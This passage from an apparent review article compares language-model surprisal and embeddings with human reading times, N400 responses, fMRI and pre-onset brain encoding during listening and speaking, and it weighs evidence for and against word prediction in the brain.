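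The cloze task may exaggerate this difference because each participant gives only one answer. Suppose everyone considers "kite" 60% likely and "plane" 40% likely, and gives the more likely word. The cloze probability of "kite" would then be 100%. The task therefore can't distinguish a group that is certain from a group that shares a slight preference.

### Reading times

Words with higher surprisal generally take longer to read, as surprisal theory predicts. Researchers measure reading times with eye tracking or with self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word.

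There has been a dispute about whether reading time depends on a word's probability or on the logarithm of its probability. Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg tested this in 2021 with 216 sets of sentences that made the same word more or less predictable. One set used "glasses":

- "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class."
- "She looks very different when she has to wear glasses in class."
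- "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses in class."

On average, the target words had cloze probabilities of about 91%, 20% and 1% in the three contexts. If reading time depends directly on probability, the drop from 91% to 20% should slow readers nearly four times as much as the drop from 20% to 1%. If it depends on surprisal, the second drop should slow them about twice as much as the first, because it adds 4.3 bits of surprisal and the first adds 2.2. Brothers and Kuperberg concluded that reading time changed linearly with probability.

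Later work mostly supports a logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, report that Shain and colleagues reanalysed the same reading times with GPT-2's probabilities in place of cloze and reached a different conclusion. Nair and Oh analysed four sets of reading data, including the original one, and found that even cloze probabilities predicted reading times much better once converted to surprisal. They also cite a logarithmic effect found in a 2026 eye-tracking replication of the 2021 experiment.

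If the effect is linear, readers mainly benefit from words they have good reason to expect, and all unlikely words slow them about equally. If it is logarithmic, "cassowary" should slow a reader more than "banana" after "I purchased a", and readers would be sensitive to differences among unlikely words that a cloze task cannot measure.

That may be why surprisal from GPT-2 often predicts reading times better than cloze does. Nair and Oh found an advantage for GPT-2 on all four of their eye-tracking measures, but no significant difference on two self-paced measures. To find the source of the advantage, they altered GPT-2's probabilities in three ways:

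| Change to GPT-2's probabilities | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Estimate them from a sample of GPT-2's answers, as many as people gave in the cloze task | Precise values for unlikely words |
| Add together the probabilities of words with similar embeddings, such as "couch" and "sofa" | Distinctions between words of similar meaning |
| Set the probabilities of rare words to zero, then apply a small uniform correction | Distinctions between rare words |

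Each change made the predictions of reading times worse. With the sample sizes matched, GPT-2 no longer outperformed cloze, so part of its advantage comes from its greater precision. A larger cloze study might predict reading times just as well. Nair and Oh also caution that nobody has shown that people's expectations distinguish "couch" from "sofa" as finely as GPT-2's probabilities do, and that the model may fit reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction.

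### Surprisal and the N400

Surprisal also predicts the size of the N400. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) used surprisal to study effects like the smaller N400 to "pines" when readers expected "palms". Participants read sentences such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed...", which ended with "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". "Rest" was the most common cloze answer. Words like "relaxation" and "sun" were equally plausible and had similarly low cloze probabilities, but "relaxation" is closer in meaning to "rest".

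Such effects may come from pre-activation, or a word may be easier to process if it resembles the words before it, with no prediction involved. Michaelov and colleagues measured predictability with surprisal from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They measured similarity by comparing the static embedding of the last word with those of the earlier words. GPT-3's surprisal explained the N400 better than similarity, cloze probability or people's plausibility ratings did. They concluded that differences in predictability could explain all the effects that had looked separate.

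Surprisal also suits the N400 because it depends only on the probability of the word that appears. In "The bill was due at the end of the hour", most readers would have expected "month". In "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key", they would not have strongly expected any particular ending. Michaelov and colleagues note that unlikely endings produce an N400 of similar size in both kinds of sentence, as they should if wrongly expecting another word does not itself increase the N400.

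However, GPT-3's success does not prove that readers predict. GPT-3 learned its probabilities from text in which words with related meanings occur in similar places, so its surprisal may reflect similarity as well as expectation. The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten measures of how closely a word was related to its context, using EEG and reading times from 56 people who read Dutch texts of about 600 words. After accounting for predictability, only the measures that used a single embedding for a whole stretch of text showed reliable effects on both the N400 and reading times. Measures based on static word embeddings, the type Michaelov's team used, did not. A better measure of similarity might therefore have explained something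 that GPT-3's surprisal missed.

The N400, the brain's usual response to an unpredictable word, is sometimes smaller than the word's surprisal would suggest. In "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam", "eat" makes no sense after "eggs" but produces only a small N400. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) proposes that readers first form a rough interpretation, and that the N400 reflects how surprising the word is under it. On this account, the N400 is small because "eat" goes well with breakfast. The remaining surprisal, which comes from what the sentence actually says, predicts a later positive voltage called the P600. If this is right, no single probability from a language model will match every stage of the brain's response.

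### Why better models can fit people worse

For several years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen recount that from about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. In experiments with the Pythia models, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that the fit to reading times improved until a model had processed about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens of training text, and then declined. The stronger models gave higher probabilities to rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, so their surprisal underestimated how much those words slow readers down.

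Lin and Schuler tested whether the same happens with brain activity, in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). They used surprisal from 17 models to predict two sets of fMRI recordings, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from smaller groups reading short passages. In both, larger models gave significantly worse predictions. The trend was weaker in the second set, where it was no longer significant after the researchers averaged the recordings across participants. Lin and Schuler expect larger recent models to do substantially worse. Larger models have done better in studies that predict fMRI from models' internal activations instead of surprisal.

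The decline doesn't affect every measure of human expectation. Michaelov and Bergen reported in 2026 that better models account better for the N400, but not for reading times.

| Human measure | Fit as models improve | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze answers | Mostly improves, with a slight decline after very long training | Jacobs and Grobol |
| N400 | Improves | Michaelov and Bergen |
| Reading times | Improves at first, then worsens | Oh and Linzen |
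| fMRI, predicted from surprisal | Worsens | Lin and Schuler |

Oh and Linzen argue that large models fit reading times badly because they learn more facts and memorise more text than people do. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability. Many readers have never learned this fact or have forgotten it, so the word slows them down. Models can also memorise idioms and famous documents, sometimes after only a few exposures.

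Several findings support this explanation. Large models assign much lower surprisal to proper names than people's reading times would suggest, and the mismatch grows with model size. Training on biology and physics textbooks helps a model predict how specialists read, but too much of that training makes the predictions worse. Models also fit reading times better when researchers weaken their access to earlier words. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts, with no control over what readers knew. They propose timing people as they read factual sentences, then testing whether those readers already knew the facts.

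They also suggest that models' predictions are too specific. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the exact word that occurred, whereas a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still expects a city. This explanation would fit the evidence that people often anticipate a general meaning, and spreading a model's probabilities more evenly improves its fit to human data. But two other results are evidence against it. Combining the probabilities of similar words worsened GPT-2's fit to reading times, and Pythia's probabilities were already more spread out than people's cloze answers. The first result may reflect the crude way of grouping words, and the second may reflect the limits of the cloze task.

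Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose the simpler explanation that reading times mostly reflect n-gram statistics, which language models learn early in training and later move away from. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the few words before it. A bigram model uses one preceding word, so for "fly a kite" it counts how often "kite" follows "a". A trigram model uses two, so it counts how often "kite" follows "fly a". A unigram model uses only the word's overall frequency.

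Their argument starts from the timing of eye movements. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and they need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the eye movement to the next. The decision to leave a word therefore comes no more than about 450 milliseconds after the reader first looks at the previous word. At that point, the brain is still producing its N400 to the previous word and hasn't finished fitting it into the sentence. Expectations that form early enough to affect eye movements must therefore often come from an incomplete understanding of the context.

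The data fit this account well. Michaelov and Levy used counts from collections of up to trillions of tokens and found that unigram and bigram surprisal correlated better with most reading times than surprisal from longer sequences did. They then tested three families of language models at different stages of training, on data from people who had read short passages or a novel. The more closely a model's surprisal resembled bigram surprisal, the better it matched the time readers first spent on a word. These two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.97 to 0.99.

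Those figures are less decisive than they look, because both kinds of similarity rise early in training and then fall, and anything else that peaked at about the same time would also produce a high correlation. The best neural models matched reading times slightly better than the n-gram counts did, so the counts miss something. Michaelov and Levy point out that texts written to be easy to follow give few opportunities to detect the effects of more distant words, and they don't claim that people use only short sequences.

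The two explanations are compatible. A model could know that Elvis was born in Tupelo when the reader doesn't, and the reader's eyes could also move on before the whole context has had an effect. The second explanation would also explain why stronger models better predict the N400 and cloze answers, since people have more time to use what they have read in both cases. If so, the poor fit to reading times partly reflects how eyes move, and does not imply that large models have become less like people in general.

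In *Large language models are human-like internally* (2025), Kuribayashi and colleagues offer another reply. They argue that researchers have been looking at the wrong part of the model, because earlier layers of large models still fit human data well even when the final output does not. The earlier layers might form predictions that resemble a reader's quick expectations, which later layers then improve with knowledge the reader lacks. If so, the decline is evidence about the models' final probabilities and much less about the steps that lead to them.

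### Misleading sentences

What psychologists call garden-path sentences lead readers towards an interpretation that turns out to be wrong. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people assume that the horse was doing the racing and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means that somebody raced the horse past the barn, and it fell. People read "fell" much faster in "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", where the structure is clear from the start.

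Language models also assign higher surprisal to the word that reveals the correct structure, but the increase is far too small to explain how much readers slow down. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites a large study by Huang and colleagues in which surprisal predicted only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown in self-paced reading.

The difference is clearest when people go back to reread. The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study that used sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Readers tend to assume that the hiker came across a dog, and have to reconsider at "was". The researchers compared their eye movements with predictions from several families of language models:

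| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in looking back from the key word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in looking back from the following word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time spent rereading | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models were much better at predicting how long people paused at an unexpected word when they kept reading forwards. Surprisal may measure how hard it is to process an unlikely word, but not the work of reinterpreting the sentence. A reader who has misunderstood "found the dog" has to work out what went wrong and build a new structure, which may take time no matter how improbable "was" had been.

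People and models may also start with different expectations. Oh and Linzen suggest that a transformer has enough memory to keep several possible structures available, while a reader may settle on one. The word "was" would then be less surprising to the model because it had never ruled out the correct structure. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this idea with models that keep only a limited number of structures available. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* reports that some neural models can account for the effects through surprisal alone, so surprisal itself may not be the problem.

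Memory probably matters in other difficult sentences too. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers have trouble working out that the rat ate the malt, and they slow down at "ate". Models' probabilities don't predict this slowdown accurately. People are also more likely than models to accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty", where the nearby singular noun "table" interferes with the plural subject "keys". Oh and Linzen think transformers are less prone to this kind of interference, possibly because they can retrieve many earlier words at once.

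### Repeated text

Vaidya and colleagues found in 2023 that people and language models diverge when they predict repeated text. With enough training, a model can copy from the first occurrence and give each repeated word a probability close to 1. People predict the repeated words much less accurately, and other research has found that their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

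Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, found the same problem in eye-tracking data from people reading a text for the second time. When the researchers included the first reading in the model's context, to match what the person had seen, surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times, although surprisal calculated without the first reading still did.

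The study also included people who were reading to find the answer to a question. Giving the model the question too did not improve its predictions. In both situations, making the model's task more like the person's did not bring their expectations closer together, which suggests that people and models use the additional information differently.

### Predictions within grammatical units

People may also predict some words more precisely than others because of where they fall in a sentence. Speech is made up of constituents, such as phrases and sentences. The words in a constituent like "a toy on a string" belong together more closely than the last word of one sentence and the first word of the next. A language model calculates probabilities the same way on both sides of a boundary between constituents.

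In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025) tested whether these boundaries affect the brain's response to surprisal. They measured surprisal for morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, such as "un" and "happy" in "unhappy". In three MEG experiments, brain activity followed surprisal more closely for morphemes inside a constituent than for those just after a boundary. The size of the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. They found the same pattern in ECoG recordings from people listening to stories in English. The study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in April 2026.

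An alternative explanation is that the model's probabilities are less accurate at sentence boundaries. A cloze task with the same material partly supported this, because people's answers also matched the model less well at the start of a sentence. But the drop was smaller than in the brain recordings, so a difference in what people could guess doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Listeners may be able to predict the first word of a new sentence when asked, but put less effort into it while listening.

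The Ernst Strüngmann Institute, which took part in the research, attributes the result to a compromise between accurate prediction and limited mental resources. It also presents the findings as evidence that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. The experiments don't establish this, because they show only that the response to surprisal is weaker across a boundary, which could also happen if the brain predicts continuously but with varying strength. The study compares brain responses with a model's surprisal and does not examine the model's activations. A transformer could represent constituents internally and still produce probabilities that don't show the same weakening at boundaries.

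### What matching expectations leave open

A good match with reading times does not establish a shared representation. An n-gram model, which is a table of word counts, correlates with reading times about as well as a neural network does, and better than some large ones. If a closer match meant more similar representations, then readers' representations would resemble the table more than they resemble those of the large networks it outperforms.

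A poor match doesn't rule out similar representations either. Someone who knows where Elvis was born and someone who doesn't will expect different words after "Elvis was born in the city of", but they could have the same concept of a city, and so could a reader and a large model. Much of the mismatch in reading times may come from differences in knowledge and memory, or from how quickly the eyes move, and none of these determines how a system represents the words it expects.

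## Brain activity before a word is heard

Controlled experiments have found signs of expected words in readers' brain activity before the words appeared, but the reading speeds were unusually slow. Since 2022, researchers have looked for similar activity in people listening to stories or talking at a normal pace. Early results suggested that the brain constantly predicts upcoming words, much as GPT-2 does, but the same analysis gives similar results for the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything.

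### How an encoding model works

Most of these studies use encoding models, which predict brain activity from descriptions of the words. In their study of nine patients who listened to a podcast, Goldstein and colleagues took these steps:

1. They marked the moment each word began and aligned the ECoG recordings to it.
2. They measured fast activity (70 to 200 cycles per second), which tends to increase when nearby neurons fire more. They did this at 161 time points, or lags, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after, averaging over 200 milliseconds each time.
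3. They replaced each word with its static GloVe embedding, a list of 50 numbers.
4. For one electrode at one lag, they fitted a linear regression to 90% of the words. The regression multiplies each of the 50 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the activity.
5. They used those weights to estimate the activity for the other 10% of the words. After repeating this with a different tenth each time, they correlated the estimates with the real activity.
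6. They repeated the procedure for every lag and every electrode.

The fifth step is necessary because a regression with 50 weights can partly fit random noise, which won't help it with new words.

Suppose the story contains "fly a kite". The regression uses the embedding of "kite" to estimate brain activity 200 milliseconds after the word begins, while the listener is hearing it. It uses the same embedding to estimate activity 500 milliseconds before the word begins, when the listener was probably hearing "fly". If these earlier estimates are better than chance, the earlier activity carries some information related to "kite". Researchers call this pre-onset encoding. The regression has separate weights for each time lag, so it could succeed at both times even if the two patterns of activity were completely different.

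### The podcast study

In Goldstein and colleagues' study, the GloVe embeddings reliably predicted the activity of 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. The predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but they were better than chance well before it began. The paper's main text gives 800 milliseconds before the word as the earliest time, while the caption to the corresponding graph gives 1,000. Some later papers give two seconds. At the podcast's pace, 800 milliseconds is a little over two words. Filtering the recordings could have spread activity backwards in time by at most 93 milliseconds, too little to explain such early predictions.

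The researchers knew that neighbouring words are related, and that this might produce pre-onset encoding without any prediction. They tried to rule it out in three ways:

- They gave each word a random list of numbers in place of its GloVe embedding, so that "kite" was no more similar to "balloon" than to "mortgage". Pre-onset encoding was weaker but still present.
- They repeated the analysis with random embeddings after removing pairs of words that occurred more than once. The effect remained.
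- They compared a regression that used only the previous word with one that used both the previous word and the upcoming one. The second predicted activity before the upcoming word better.

The next word was among GPT-2's five most probable words about 62% of the time. For the other 38%, the researchers compared brain activity with the embeddings of both the word GPT-2 had guessed and the word the listener heard. In an example from the paper, the story begins "deep in the" and GPT-2 guesses "ocean", but the next word is "rainforest". In these cases, brain activity matched the guess before the word began and the word itself afterwards. The result was the same when the researchers used people's guesses instead of GPT-2's. They concluded that activity before a word reflects what the listener expects, even when the expectation is wrong.

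The overall level of activity also varied with GPT-2's probabilities. Before a word, activity was higher when GPT-2's predictions were more certain (lower entropy). About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was higher when GPT-2 had given that word a lower probability (higher surprisal).

Contextual embeddings from GPT-2 predicted brain activity better than GloVe embeddings did, and as early as four seconds before the word. The researchers took each word's contextual embedding from the position just before it, where GPT-2 computes its probabilities for the word, so the embedding describes the preceding text. Four seconds before the word, the listener had already heard most of that text or was hearing it, so the result doesn't mean that listeners predict eleven words ahead. GloVe embeddings are a better test of timing because each describes only one word.

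Goldstein and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse, training a neural network to identify words from brain activity. The network did better than chance starting about a second before the word was heard, using activity averaged over a 625-millisecond window.

### A claim about predictions further ahead

If listeners predict the next word, they might also anticipate later ones. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) looked for evidence of this in fMRI recordings from 304 people, who listened to stories for 26 minutes on average. They first predicted the recordings from GPT-2's activations at each word, then measured how much these predictions improved when they added GPT-2's activations for seven consecutive later words.

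The improvement was greatest when the seven words ended eight words after the current one, which is about three seconds ahead in these stories. On average, the correlation between predicted and real activity rose by 23%. Adding random activations did not help. The most useful distance was longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, although the difference between two of the main language areas was only about one word. When the researchers separated grammar from meaning, grammatical information was most useful about five words ahead and meaning about eight. They concluded that the brain makes several predictions at once, and that the frontal and parietal areas make the more distant and abstract ones.

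There are two problems with this conclusion. First, GPT-2's activations at a later word depend on all the words before it, including the current one. Adding them might therefore improve the description of what the listener has already heard, without capturing anything the listener predicts. Second, fMRI can't separate responses to neighbouring words, and each scan here took about 1.5 seconds, in which the listener heard roughly four words.

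Caucheteux and colleagues also replaced the real later words with a continuation generated by GPT-2, and the improvement was similar but smaller. Listeners never heard the generated words, so this improvement can't come from a response to hearing them. But GPT-2 based the continuation on words the listener had already heard, so it may just be a richer description of that context.

### Similar results without a brain

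In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) propose that the regression can predict brain activity before a word is heard without the brain predicting that word. Neighbouring words in natural speech often share a topic, as in "pine tree", or a grammatical feature, as in "he goes", and some, such as "Sherlock Holmes", tend to occur together. Someone who reads "Holmes" can therefore guess that the word before it was "Sherlock". In the same way, a regression given the embedding of "Holmes" can estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener did not expect "Holmes".

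A toy example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each word is a single number, and that brain activity reflects only the word the listener is hearing now. The current word has a correlation of 0.15 with the activity, and neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The next word's only connection to the activity is through the current word, so the two correlations multiply:

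correlation of next word with current activity = 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045

In this example, the next word correlates with the listener's brain activity even though the listener predicts nothing. The correlation of 0.045 is small, but these studies use thousands of words. With 5,000 independent words, chance alone would usually produce a correlation between about −0.03 and 0.03, so 0.045 would be statistically significant. With 85,000, the range would be about −0.007 to 0.007.

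Pre-onset encoding is stronger for predictable words, which researchers had taken as a second sign of prediction. The example also explains this difference, because predictable words are usually more closely related to the words before them. If the correlation between neighbouring words were 0.4 for predictable words and 0.2 for unpredictable ones, their apparent pre-onset encoding would be 0.06 and 0.03.

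Schönmann and colleagues first confirmed that both signs occur in MEG recordings. Three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 85,700 words. Embeddings predicted their brain activity before each word began. The predictions were 17% to 46% better for words that were GPT-2's top guess than for other words, depending on the listener and the period before the word.

They then replaced the brain recordings with two things that contain information about the speech but cannot predict it. One was the embedding of the word the narrator was saying at each moment, and they tested whether the next word's embedding could predict it. The other was the sound of the speech, described by each word's loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. Both signs of prediction appeared with the embeddings and with the sound.

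They also tested two ways of removing the relationships between words. The first, which Goldstein and colleagues had also used, deletes repeated word pairs. This halved the amount of text from the Sherlock Holmes stories. The second, residualisation, is similar to another method Goldstein and colleagues had used. It uses a regression to estimate each word's embedding from the previous word's, then subtracts the estimate. In "You know my methods", this removes the part of the embedding for "know" that can be predicted from the embedding for "You".

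| Does the upcoming word's embedding predict...? | Brain activity | Earlier word embeddings | Earlier sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After deleting repeated word pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After residualisation | Yes | No | Yes |

Residualisation made it impossible to predict the earlier embeddings, but the earlier sound could still be predicted. This is because the altered embedding of "Holmes" still identifies the word, and "Sherlock" still tends to precede it in the recording. The regression can learn directly that "Holmes" often follows a certain sound. It could learn in the same way that "Holmes" often follows a certain pattern of brain activity, so changing the embeddings can't solve the problem.

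Schönmann and colleagues found the same results in the sound of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. They told reviewers that the upcoming word predicted the earlier sound with a higher correlation than Goldstein and colleagues had reported for brain activity. But brain recordings contain a lot of noise that a soundtrack doesn't, and noise lowers correlations, so the correlation could be lower for brain activity even if the brain does predict words.

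A second set of MEG recordings provides some further support. Its 27 participants heard computer-generated speech, with changes in speed and silences between sentences. Predictable words had no advantage in either the brain activity or the sound. Schönmann and colleagues take this to mean that the brain result depends on the properties of the speech. However, this set had less than a tenth as much data per person, which could also explain the missing effect in the brain activity.

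One reviewer asked why relationships between words should count as an alternative to prediction, since people presumably learn those relationships and use them to predict. Schönmann and colleagues replied that representing a word related to the next one is different from expecting the next one. For example, a recording of someone saying "Sherlock" contains a clue to the next word, but the recording doesn't expect "Holmes". The brain may well use the clue, and Schönmann and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that pre-onset encoding would look much the same if it didn't.

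This problem also arises outside language. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* (2025) reanalysed an MEG study in which listeners' brains had seemed to represent an expected tone before it played, and reported that the most likely tone in the sequences was also physically close to the previous one. The lingering response to the previous tone could therefore look like a prediction of the next.

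### Whether the wrong guesses escape the problem

The result with GPT-2's wrong guesses isn't one of Schönmann and colleagues' two signs of prediction, so it might seem to avoid their criticism. The listener never heard "ocean", so the activity can't be a response to that word or have leaked backwards from a later part of the recording.

However, GPT-2 predicts "ocean" from earlier words such as "deep", so the embedding of "ocean" carries information about those words. A regression could use that information to estimate how the listener's brain responded to "deep". "Rainforest" is less closely related to the preceding words, which is why GPT-2 gave it a lower probability, so its embedding should produce worse estimates. Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern before the word began. Once the listener hears "rainforest", its embedding should produce better estimates than that of "ocean",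 whether or not the listener had expected "ocean". People's guesses have the same weakness, since they also depend on the preceding words.

GPT-2's wrong guesses therefore don't show whether the brain predicts upcoming words or only responds to what it has heard. One could test this by using the wrong guesses to predict the sound of the earlier words. If they predicted it better than the words that actually followed, the brain-activity result would no longer be good evidence of prediction.

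### Whether activity looks the same before and after the word

If a listener activates "kite" before hearing it, one might expect the brain activity before the word to resemble the response to hearing it. An ordinary encoding model can't test this because it fits separate weights at each lag. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted the weights at one lag and tested them at others, a method called temporal generalisation. They used the podcast recordings and the MEG recordings of the Sherlock Holmes stories.

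Like the earlier studies, they found pre-onset encoding starting up to a second before the word. It remained after they removed information about the previous eight words from each embedding and deleted repeated word pairs. But the weights that worked best after a word began, at about 300 milliseconds, hardly worked before it. These weights transferred only to a short period just before the word and could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the pre-onset encoding.

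Azizpour and colleagues then removed from the earlier activity anything they could predict from the activity after the word began. If pre-onset encoding came from activating the word early, this should have eliminated it. The small amount of transfer disappeared, but most of the pre-onset encoding remained. They concluded that pre-onset encoding does not come from pre-activation.

In the published reviews of *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, one reviewer objected that a prediction need not use the same code as the response to a word. Before "kite" arrives, the brain might represent a few general features, or a range of possible words, and change to a different pattern when the listener hears the word. If so, the weights would not transfer even though the listener had made a prediction. The reviewer thought the result ruled out only the idea that listeners produce an early copy of their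 response to the word.

The brain's response to a word keeps changing after it begins, which strengthens the objection. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, found that the brain uses different patterns of activity over time to process the same feature of speech. Azizpour and colleagues saw similar changes in their data, where weights fitted at one time after a word often failed at another. If the pattern for "kite" changes while the listener is processing the word, it is not surprising that the pattern is different before the word is heard.

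Azizpour and colleagues accepted that temporal generalisation rules out only predictions that use the same code as the response to hearing the word, but replied that a second analysis, modelled on the one by Caucheteux and colleagues, is evidence against prediction in other codes too. They used the current word's embedding to predict brain activity and tested whether adding the next word's embedding improved the prediction. A regression can find the next word in any code that is linearly related to its embedding, even if that code differs from the response to hearing the word.

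Adding the next word did not improve the predictions until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words in the recordings came 230 to 240 milliseconds apart on average, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Words further ahead also helped only after the narrator had said them. Adding earlier words improved the predictions straight away. The results were much the same in a frontal region where pre-onset encoding is usually strong.

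This test suits the toy example, where the next word has a correlation of 0.045 with current activity only because both are related to the current word. Adding the next word to a regression that already includes the current word would not improve the fit, but it should if the listener were also predicting.

Azizpour and colleagues report the same result with GloVe embeddings, which addresses a possible objection to the GPT-2 result. GPT-2 uses its embedding of the current word to calculate the next word's probability, so that embedding already contains information about the next word. The next word might then add little even if the listener had predicted it. GloVe embeddings contain no such information about the particular sentence.

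The result is harder to reconcile with two others. Goldstein and colleagues found that they could predict the activity before a word better when they added that word to the previous one. Azizpour and colleagues themselves found that the next word's embedding could predict earlier activity even after they had removed information about the previous eight words, so adding it to the current word should have improved their predictions at least a little. It may have, but a reviewer pointed out that their paper mostly lacks significance tests and measures of variability, which makes it difficult to tell a small improvement from none.

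The reviewers also objected that the study gave GPT-2 only the previous 50 tokens, while earlier studies used much longer contexts. They also objected that it left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which are more likely to be long and rich in meaning. The editors of the journal *eLife* called the evidence for the main conclusions incomplete, and Azizpour and colleagues have said they will repeat the analyses with longer contexts, the missing words and significance tests.

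A reviewer also questioned whether the effect of earlier words is a sign of postdiction, as Azizpour and colleagues call it. The reviewer noted that listeners often can't recognise a word until it is nearly over, so they would still be processing it when the next word begins. Azizpour and colleagues replied that the word before the previous one also improved the predictions. Even so, continuing to represent an earlier word is different from using later words to reinterpret it.

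### Words that nobody says

Several newer studies report evidence for prediction. *The Road Not Taken* (2025), the closest to the wrong-guess analysis, used ECoG recordings of spontaneous conversations to test whether the brain activates several possible words at once. Language models ranked the words that could have come next. The embeddings of likely words predicted brain activity before the next word, even when nobody went on to say those words. The average embedding of several likely words predicted this activity better than the embedding of any single one, and averaging over more words improved the predictions further.

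We would expect this if prediction is graded, and it would make listeners more like language models, which give some probability to every word. The study also reports behavioural evidence that people recognised words more quickly when a model ranked them as likely continuations, and that speakers left shorter gaps before such words.

Averaging over more candidates may also summarize the context better. After "fly a", the average of "kite", "plane" and "drone" is strongly related to flying, and so is the listener's response to the word "fly". The brain could therefore respond only to "fly" and still appear to represent all three candidates. The effect remained when the researchers gave words random embeddings, but Schönmann and colleagues found that random embeddings also predict the sound of the preceding speech.

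The study also reports that regressions fitted during listening worked during speaking, and the reverse. If the activity does represent possible words, listeners and speakers may use a similar code for them. That would help connect studies of comprehension in people with studies of generation in models. But a speaker has also just processed the preceding words, by saying them, so a shared response to those words could produce the same transfer.

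### Speakers compared with listeners

The difference between listening and speaking may provide better evidence. In *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded four patients with epilepsy during about 100 hours of everyday conversation in hospital. The patients said about 230,000 words and heard about 290,000. The researchers used Llama-2 to find the most predictable 30% of words and the least predictable 30%, and tested how well the words' static embeddings predicted brain activity.

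As patients listened, encoding was stronger for predictable words from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the words began, mainly in a frontal language area. This matches the podcast study, but it is also one of the signs that Schönmann and colleagues found in the sound of speech.

When patients were speaking, the result reversed. Before a word began, encoding was stronger for unpredictable words at 110 of 123 electrodes and for predictable words at only 4. The researchers also found this reversal when they used GPT-2, and when they compared the same words in predictable and unpredictable contexts. Speakers paused 100 to 150 milliseconds longer before unpredictable words.

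Relationships between neighbouring words don't easily explain the reversal. Unpredictable words are less closely related to the words before them, so in the toy example they would have weaker pre-onset encoding. A more natural explanation is that speakers have already chosen the word and are preparing to say it. However, because pauses are longer before unpredictable words, the half-second before those words contains less of the previous word. This could change how well the regression works for reasons unrelated to planning.

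A speaker's brain has information about a word just before the speaker says it, which is unsurprising because the speaker has to prepare the right movements. The result is still useful because it suggests that this method can detect information about an upcoming word when there is good reason to think it exists. It does not show how far ahead speakers plan, or whether the word they have in mind affects the words before it.

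Goldstein, Wang and colleagues argue that speakers, unlike language models, have a process for producing informative words. A model picks each word from a list of probabilities, whereas a speaker may choose an unlikely word because it expresses what they want to say. But the study used the models only to calculate probabilities and obtain static embeddings, so it did not test whether the models' activations contain anything comparable to a speaker's plan.

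### The amount of activity before predictable nouns

Another approach is to measure how much brain activity occurs before a word, without trying to find out what it represents. In *The predictive brain*, Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG and MEG from 29 people listening to an audiobook and used three language models to estimate how predictable each noun was. When a noun was more predictable, there was more brain activity before it began and a smaller N400 after. In the EEG recordings, the additional activity was over the left frontal and temporal areas.

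The podcast study had found a similar relationship between GPT-2's certainty and the level of brain activity before a word. Both results resemble the semantic readiness potential, the slow voltage that controlled experiments have recorded before predictable words. But more activity before "kite" could reflect general readiness or a response to the preceding words that make "kite" predictable.

In a companion study, *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues (2026) reported brain activity before nouns began, and that nouns were easier than verbs to predict from Llama's activations. They did not try to map the model's activations onto the brain recordings, so the similarity is only at the level of broad word classes.

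The way they processed the recordings also makes the timing uncertain. They kept only slow activity, from one to four cycles per second, using a filter that spreads a response forwards and backwards in time. One cycle at these speeds lasts between 250 and 1,000 milliseconds, so some of the response to a noun could appear to start before the noun. They also measured all activity relative to its average over the second before the word, the same period in which they looked for anticipation.

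### How a better test could work

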